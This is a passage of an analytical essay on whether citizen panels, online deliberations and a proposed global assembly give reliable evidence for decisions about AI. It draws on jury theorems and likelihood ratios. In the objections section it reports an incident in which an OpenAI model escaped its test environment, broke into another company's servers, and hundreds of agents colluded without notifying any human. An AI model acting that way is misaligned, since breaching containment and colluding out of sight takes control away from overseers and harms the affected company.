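The filter is also only partly fair to minorities. The consensus score lets the smaller opinion group block a statement that most people support. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper that compares AI alignment with law, understates this protection when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the score protects only groups that the software detects from their votes. If a tenth of each group strongly objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. People with a rare disability, for example, would probably be spread across both groups and could not block anything.

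Their interests did well anyway, and had the clearest effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, that it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains how Claude should weigh different considerations. Anthropic's own staff wrote that document, with feedback from outside experts.

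### The 2023 exercise on AI risks

A few months before the work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project ran a similar exercise with OpenAI. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that 1,000 Americans took part over two weeks in June. They completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as AI is made safe for the public, and voted on each other's endings.

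People using the voting tool, All Our Ideas, saw two statements at a time and chose which mattered more. This has an advantage over Polis because people can't agree with every statement. It also ranks the statements, which is closer to the theorem, where some answers are better than others.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote 44, but participants wrote all of the top five. If authorship made no difference to the ranking, the chance of that would be about 0.3%. This is good evidence that letting people add their own statements matters, but weaker evidence that their statements were wiser. Some of the top five were very broad, such as the statement that AI should help people and not hurt them.

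The highest-ranked statement was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The lowest-ranked statement called for dropping regulation and letting the technology run wild. Statements about AI taking over or developing survival instincts came sixth among 15 categories, so these participants considered a risk that the panels chosen by lot mostly left out.

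The moderators removed one statement, that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because nobody could act on it. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to advise a company that builds AI, but the ranking then can't show how many people would have preferred not to build it. The opening words of the sentence already implied that somebody would make AI safe.

The exercise fares the same as Collective Constitutional AI on the conditions. Participants compared statements but couldn't revise them, and the Collective Intelligence Project's staff wrote the six recommendations. Six participants discussed a draft with OpenAI at a roundtable. One said that AI could weaken people's ability to think critically, much as GPS has weakened their ability to find their way, and that she saw herself falling into this trap. Such a conversation can improve a proposal, but this one involved 0.6% of the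 participants and took place after the vote.

The organisers doubted that the public could do every part of the job. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) quotes Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, as saying that you can't ask people what tests they would design for AI models. Her co-founder Saffron Huang added that the public's worries should count, while experts know what it is plausible to test. Amir and colleagues suggested a similar division of labour, in which a large group proposes answers and experts choose among them.

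OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. It agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough testing and pointed to work it was already doing, but did not commit to a specific change.

### Opinions that change from day to day

OpenAI also paid ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI reports in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) that many of the teams found public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The company gives no figures and doesn't say whether the same people changed their minds or different people answered on different days.

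Either explanation would matter for Collective Constitutional AI, because so many statements were close to the cut-off that a modest shift in opinion could have produced a noticeably different constitution a week later. The right way for a chatbot to handle medical questions presumably doesn't change from day to day, so opinions that change daily must partly reflect something else, such as the news. OpenAI concludes that a process should capture deeper values that are hard to change, and should also be sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real changes of view. Polling often would give a better picture of opinion, but the average opinion can still be wrong.

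Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were generally more supportive of how AI models behave. Anthropic also recruited online, and its screening of participants probably skewed its sample further toward optimists.

The teams' experience also supports the worry about vague statements. One team, Collective Dialogues, wrote policies that at least 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But one of its popular clauses, with 85% support on average, said the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise and understanding improves, which people could vote for even if they disagreed completely about the policy.

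In August 2025, OpenAI looked for disagreement instead. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. Looking for disagreement could catch mistakes that a search for consensus would miss. But it was still a survey, and OpenAI decided which objections to accept.

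### Engaged California

California has opened the same kind of exercise to the whole state. The Governor's Office announced a two-phase programme in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Any resident could answer an online questionnaire, and a smaller group "reflective of the California workforce" would then discuss the ideas live. The questionnaire's dates were 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026).

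Governor Gavin Newsom released a report on Californians' priorities for AI on 13 October 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

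Anyone could answer the questionnaire, so the respondents were not a random sample of Californians. Someone who had lost work to AI or lived near a planned data centre had more reason to respond than someone with no strong feelings. Choosing a second group that reflects the workforce can balance the live discussions by traits such as occupation, but it doesn't make the questionnaire answers more representative. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants, but even a large number wouldn't correct for this self-selection.

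Letting anyone take part can help find ideas, as with the Irish jury on health care, because people with unusual knowledge can come forward. One Californian suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted companies to support more peer-reviewed studies. But open participation makes claims about what Californians as a whole want much less reliable than they would be with a representative sample.

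Government Technology reports that a large language model helps the state's staff find themes in the thousands of comments and sort them for the final report. Anthropic's staff did this job by hand when they merged similar statements, and both methods risk losing whatever made a comment different. The questionnaire was about AI and work, but none of the state's three themes, as worded in the announcement, is specifically about jobs. Residents may have cared more about other things, or the sorting may have put their worries about work under broader headings.

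The live discussions could come closer to the aggregation condition than anything in the other online exercises, because they are meant to examine ideas from the first phase and turn them into possible recommendations. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether participants can rewrite those ideas or only comment on them. The announcement also places the results alongside laws that Newsom already supports, including one on transparency for the most powerful AI models. As with the panels chosen by lot, recommendations that match what the organiser already favoured are weak evidence that the organiser was right.

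## How much weight the conclusions can bear

The published records don't show whether the participants in any of these exercises met the Hong–Page theorem's capability condition, and several exercises clearly failed another of its conditions. The theorem therefore gives no reason either to trust or to reject their conclusions.

Even without the theorem, an endorsement can be evidence that a proposal is good, because people who have spent several days on a question may well endorse good proposals more often than bad ones.

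### From an endorsement to a probability

Suppose panels endorse 70% of the correct proposals they consider and 50% of the incorrect ones. They are then 70/50 = 1.4 times as likely to endorse a correct proposal as an incorrect one. This number is the likelihood ratio, and a reader who learns of an endorsement multiplies the odds that the proposal is correct by it. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.4 to 1, a probability of 1.4/2.4, or about 58%.

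If another panel endorses the same proposal, the effect depends on how the panels are related.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the proposal is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One panel endorses it | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Another panel merely repeats that verdict | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| Another panel endorses it, but had a 50% chance of merely repeating | 1.59 to 1 | 61% |
| Another, fully independent panel endorses it | 1.96 to 1 | 66% |

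Two panels are fully independent if, once we know whether the proposal is correct, one panel's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's. Even with fully independent panels, a reader would need nine endorsements and no rejections to be more than 95% confident that the proposal is correct.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for panels on AI. To measure them, researchers would have to find out what happened to many proposals, including some that governments adopted after panels had rejected them.

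An endorsement also carries less weight when the reader doesn't know the panel's rates. She might think it equally likely that the panel has the rates above or that it endorses 60% of proposals whether or not they are correct. She should then average the rates, which gives 65% for correct proposals and 55% for incorrect ones, and her confidence in an endorsed proposal should rise only from 50% to 54%. A "cannot be told" on capability weakens an endorsement by roughly this much. Evidence that the members dropped faulty proposals for good reasons would justify a larger rise, and evidence that they would have backed the organiser's favourite idea regardless would justify a smaller one.

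Readers can learn more from a rejection than from an endorsement. At the original rates, a panel rejects 30% of correct proposals and 50% of incorrect ones, so a rejection lowers the probability that a proposal is correct from 50% to 37.5%. Panels that approve nearly everything, as the Belgian members did, give readers few rejections to learn from.

Panels can also influence each other without copying blindly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman warned novices against counting the experts on each side, partly because experts may not be independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that the principle Goldman relied on is not generally true. A panel that reads and checks an earlier panel's report adds some evidence. If it would endorse 95% of the correct proposals that the earlier panel endorsed but only 80% of the incorrect ones, its agreement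 raises the reader's confidence that a proposal is correct from 58% to 62%.

### Whether voting can fill the gap

Many of the exercises ended in votes or ratings, which the theorem doesn't cover. The best-known mathematical case for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) gives its classic form. This form assumes that an odd number of people vote independently between two options, one of which is correct, and that each person has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct one. The probability that the majority is right then increases as the group grows, and approaches 1.

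If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 41 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 is almost certainly wrong. Voters could easily be right less than half the time on a question whose obvious answer is wrong, such as the Geography puzzle.

The theorem therefore needs a capability condition of its own, and nobody has tested whether the participants in these exercises meet it. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson address this uncertainty by starting with a range of possible competence levels and revising it in light of the vote. The result depends heavily on the starting range. If a reader thinks voters are as likely to be right 40% of the time as 60%, even a unanimous vote should not change her mind about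 which answer to believe, because that vote is equally likely whichever answer is correct.

Independence is an even bigger problem. If 40 independent voters were each right 55% of the time, they would all choose the right answer about once in 24 billion tries. Even if each were right 90% of the time, they would all be right only about 1.5% of the time. So when a real panel votes 40 to 0, either the question was very easy or the members influenced each other, and the votes can't be counted as 40 separate pieces of evidence.

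Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that voters notoriously violate the independence assumption. They start from assumptions they consider more defensible and prove that large crowds do better than small groups but can still be wrong. A large crowd can fail when everyone relies on the same evidence, because extra voters help the group interpret that evidence, but the evidence itself may be misleading.

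*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) also finds a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Public deliberations face this tension because a shared briefing can make members both more competent and less independent.

### Voters who follow the same leader

In Karge's model, voters may approve several options, and the one with the most votes wins. An opinion leader, such as a lobbyist or a pundit, approves some of the options but doesn't vote. The leader's influence is π, the probability that a voter copies the leader instead of using their own judgment. Voters who use their own judgment favour the right option over any wrong one by a margin Δp on average. With two options, Δp = 0.1 means that 55% would choose the right one and 45% the wrong one.

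With n voters and m options, and a leader who approves the right option with probability p̂, the group's chance of success is at least

1 − (m − 1)[p̂e^(−½nΔp²(1 − π)²) + (1 − p̂)e^(−½n(Δp(1 − π) − π)²)].

The part that begins with p̂ covers the cases in which the leader approves the right option, and the part that begins with 1 − p̂ covers the others. This guarantee approaches 1 in large groups only if the voters who think for themselves can outweigh a leader who is wrong. That requires Δp(1 − π) to be greater than π, or

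π < Δp/(1 + Δp).

When Δp is 0.1, the limit is about 0.09. If 50 of 1,000 voters copy a leader who is wrong, the other 950 split about 522 to 428, and the right option wins 522 to 478. If 100 copy the leader, the other 900 split 495 to 405, and the right option loses 505 to 495. Adding voters doesn't help, because the number of followers grows in proportion. Above the limit, a very large group voting between two options is right only when the leader is right.

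Karge gives an example with half a million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of choosing the better of two candidates. If they vote independently, the worse candidate wins or ties less than once in a trillion elections. But if each voter has a 1% chance of copying a leader who is right 50.5% of the time, the guaranteed chance that the better candidate wins falls to about 51%.

The model also has its own version of diversity beating ability. It compares two groups of the same size. Voters in the more able group have a margin that is larger by λ, and voters in the more diverse group are less likely to copy the leader, by ε. The diverse group has at least as good a guarantee if

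ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δp).

With π = 0.2, Δp = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, ε must be about 0.06. For a vote between two options, this means reducing the share of copiers from 20% to about 14% helps as much as raising each voter's own accuracy from 65% to 70%.

Karge derives this threshold for the worst case, in which the leader never approves the right option. The comparison is also between guaranteed minimums, which can be far below a group's actual accuracy. For example, suppose 41 voters are each right 65% of the time on their own and copy a leader 10% of the time, and the leader is right half the time. Their guaranteed minimum chance of success is only 61%, but their actual chance is about 93%.

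Diversity in this model also just means that voters don't copy the same leader. They may all think about the problem in the same way, and they can't improve the options. So the result is useful for judging votes, but it doesn't extend to the problem-solving that Hong and Page described.

### The briefing as an opinion leader

A briefing can affect a panel as the leader does, because it influences everyone but has no vote. If the members would be right 55% of the time on their own, the limit of 0.09 corresponds to fewer than four people in a panel of 40, and a weekend of reading and talks probably sways more than that.

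A briefing can make a panel more or less accurate. Suppose it sways 30% of a panel of 41 whose members would reach the right answer about 74% of the time by voting independently. With the briefing, the panel is right about 99% of the time when the briefing points to the right answer, but only about 7% of the time when it doesn't. The panel therefore succeeds about 81% of the time if the briefing is right in 80% of cases, and about 62% of the time if it is right in 60%. In this example, the briefing has to be right about 73% of the time to match independent voting.

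A good briefing teaches panel members facts and gives the arguments on several sides, which makes them better judges without telling them how to vote. Organisers could fairly object that the model leaves this out. But even a balanced briefing can still mislead everyone in the same way if it omits an option or relies on a bad forecast. So a reader who wants to know whether a panel was right should spend at least as much time on the briefing as on the vote.

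The same reasoning applies to counting groups. Meta's 166 small groups in 2023 had the same briefing material, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 166 separately briefed panels. Even in different countries, panels' views may have a common source. The Belgian panel and the Irish jury both wanted people involved in AI-assisted decisions, but that idea was already common in policy documents, including the EU's AI Act.

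An organiser could test whether briefings shape the groups' conclusions by having a trade union brief half the groups and an AI company brief the other half. If both halves reached the same conclusion, it would be harder to attribute the agreement to either briefing.

### Weight by type of claim

These exercises provide the best evidence about informed preferences, which ordinary polls don't measure. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%, and every poll worded the question differently. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap, because polls of 1,000 people have a margin of error of about three points.

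All five polls found a majority for this view, so they are strong evidence of what Americans think now. A well-run deliberative poll would be stronger evidence of what they would think after learning more, at least until opinion shifts again.

Panels can also be good evidence about acceptable trade-offs, such as how many false alarms people would tolerate for each cancer found early. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* cites the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while considering social justice and which burdens were acceptable. Experts have less of an advantage on questions like these, because a good answer depends largely on what reasonable people would accept.

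The members have to weigh the real trade-off, though. If the briefing promises ten false alarms per cancer and the real number is 50, they haven't consented to the real trade-off. A conclusion like "We would accept up to ten" is useful because it still holds if the estimate changes. Small panels are also imprecise, so a split of 16 to 14 is almost no evidence of what the country thinks.

*Overlooked concerns* can carry weight without majority support. When a few people at Meta's wearables forum said that always-on glasses could help disabled users, a designer could check this without knowing how many others agreed. The panel's competence matters much less for these concerns because each can be judged on its merits. Variety among members is also most obviously useful here.

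A panel's support is weak evidence about a policy's effects, and it matters very little once someone has measured the results. For example, Tang, Taiwan's founding minister of digital affairs, describes a 2024 assembly on deepfake scam advertisements. The organisers texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas, then chose a group of 447 people to resemble the population. The participants deliberated at tables of ten, and members had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further.

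Tang (2026) reports that 85% endorsed the main package of recommendations and the rest said they could live with it. Within a year, scam advertisements that impersonated people had fallen by 94%. The fall is much better evidence that the policy works than the vote is. Even if such a fall were only ten times as likely with a policy that works as with one that doesn't, it would raise the reader's confidence that the policy works from 58% to 93%.

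Tang attributes the fall to giving people a voice instead of building a smarter filter. The figures can't be used to separate the effect of consulting people from the effect of the measures they recommended, which officials might have chosen without an assembly. They also don't show whether scammers switched to advertisements that don't impersonate anyone. Still, follow-up of this kind could eventually replace the invented rates of 70% and 50% with real ones.

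Panels' estimates of the *probability of catastrophe* deserve very little weight. Members can't test their estimates or learn from many similar cases, so they depend almost entirely on what they hear. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. If a panel heard Hubinger and then adopted his figure, it would mostly be repeating him. Experts disagree about such numbers, and a panel that has just heard from those experts can't settle the disagreement by voting.

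A panel could still say how much risk is acceptable. If its members would not accept more than one chance in 1,000, and serious estimates range from one in 100 to one in ten, the risk is too high by their standard whichever estimate is right. But if some serious estimates were below one in 1,000, the decision would depend on which estimate is right, and the panel couldn't settle that.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

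The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would have to deal with several of these types of claim. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that these steps won't stop the race. The United States and China each fear that holding back would give the other an advantage, and American companies and officials use that fear as their main argument against binding rules.

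They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing trust that the others will stay. The stag stands for enough time to make AI safe, and the hare stands for a temporary lead.

The following invented payoffs show why trust matters. They are for one country, and a higher number is better.

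| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Slowing down is better only if q is above two thirds. The country would therefore slow down without being forced to, but only if it were convinced that its rival probably would too.

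The evaluators could verify that a company is keeping its pace, but the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government would have little reason to feel reassured. This is why Landemore and Tang want an independent assembly as a witness.

This argument depends on the assembly's credibility, not on diverse groups solving problems better. The assembly has to be credible and hard to capture, and a lottery may help because nobody chooses the members for their loyalty. Elsewhere, Tang defends lotteries on statistical grounds. Samples of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same things, so using a small one saves time. But most people are never invited and need other ways to take part. Agreement between samples is a good sign that they measure opinion reliably, but the people in both could be mistaken.

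An assembly drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about 17 Chinese and four American members in every 100. The US government seems unlikely to accept such a body as neutral on a question of national power, and members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments. Organisers could give countries equal numbers of seats or protect members' identities, but nobody knows whether the American or Chinese government would then believe the assembly. The assembly would also depend on the evaluators for its facts, so it could not reassure anyone who distrusted them.

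The comparison with a stag hunt could also be wrong. If racing while the rival slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no witness could change that. Hendrix quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, the American payoffs may be closer to these. Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead isn't worth having if it might ruin everyone, including the leader. But that won't persuade a government that thinks such ruin is unlikely. The disagreement is then about the probability of catastrophe, on which an assembly's opinion carries little weight.

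### Objections to the proposal

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues against asking assemblies to diagnose technical incidents, because they are slow and usually lack specialised knowledge, and because giving them the necessary details could create new risks. Tang describes an incident from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents colluded, and none tried to notify a human. An assembly could do little to work out how this happened or to stop it.

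Landemore and Tang can reply that they leave inspection to the evaluators. But if evaluators disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the assembly has to decide whom to believe. The same post suggests a better use for the assembly, which could set limits for emergency action in advance and later review whether institutions stayed within them. For example, it could require a company to pause training after any break-in by one of its models, and leave it to specialists to establish whether a break-in occurred. Setting the rule is partly a judgment about acceptable risk, so the assembly's view would deserve some weight. The rule wouldn't help with unforeseen dangers.

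Another worry is that early results may become hard to change, mainly under the faster plan that Landemore published in August 2026. In that plan, AI models would first consult a large part of the world's population through existing chatbots and produce a draft within months. People would then deliberate online with each other, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could approve, amend or replace the earlier results. Unlike the argument about witnesses, this plan relies partly on diversity, since Landemore expects the later stages to bring in a wider range of minds that can catch what a narrower range would miss.

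Landemore recognises the danger and replies that, if there is time, the slower stages would take over before the first draft became hard to change. She adds that democratic constitutions also began with serious exclusions, such as denying women the vote, and that later generations corrected them. This reply is only partly convincing. American women did not gain a constitutional right to vote until more than 130 years after the US Constitution was drafted. Landemore also wants the global text to gain authority as governments and campaigners cite it, which would make it harder to change. A fixed expiry date for the first draft would be a better safeguard than hoping to replace it.

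Biased AI models could also distort the first stage. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and they tended to show less moral diversity than exists worldwide. If a few similar models summarised everyone's answers, they would have much the same effect as the opinion leader in Karge's model, and their errors would not cancel out even with a billion participants. Landemore suggests reporting results by region and having several models debate, which would leave a record of their disagreements. This would help only where the models' biases differ.

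A broader objection is that relying on small groups chosen by lot idealises politics. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that such groups offer democracy without the struggle over power and resources. He draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who compared a representative sample to a map, which gives information about the land but was never authorised to act for it. Similarly, a panel that OpenAI convenes can't bind the public or the company, and it has usually disbanded before anyone could hold its members to account. Farrell adds that AI companies like to consult people on awkward questions about how chatbots should behave while keeping control of release decisions and profits.

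Much of this objection is about legitimacy, and an unaccountable panel can still be right. But the objection also affects the evidence. If a company never asks a panel whether it should release a product, the panel's silence doesn't imply approval. Organised groups also have a reason to look for flaws that a disinterested stranger may miss. In the United States, doctors, scientists, patients and donor families argued for about a decade over how to allocate donated kidneys fairly, and each side had strong reasons to examine the others' proposed formulas.

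Defenders of panels can reply that panels don't have to replace parties, unions or campaigns, and that organised groups often leave out people who have no time to organise. Landemore also asks governments to give assemblies official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results, which would answer part of the complaint about power. Farrell's account of panels as a source of information about the public fits the evidence on preferences well, but it is too narrow for overlooked concerns, since a member can notice something that neither the public nor the organisers had considered.
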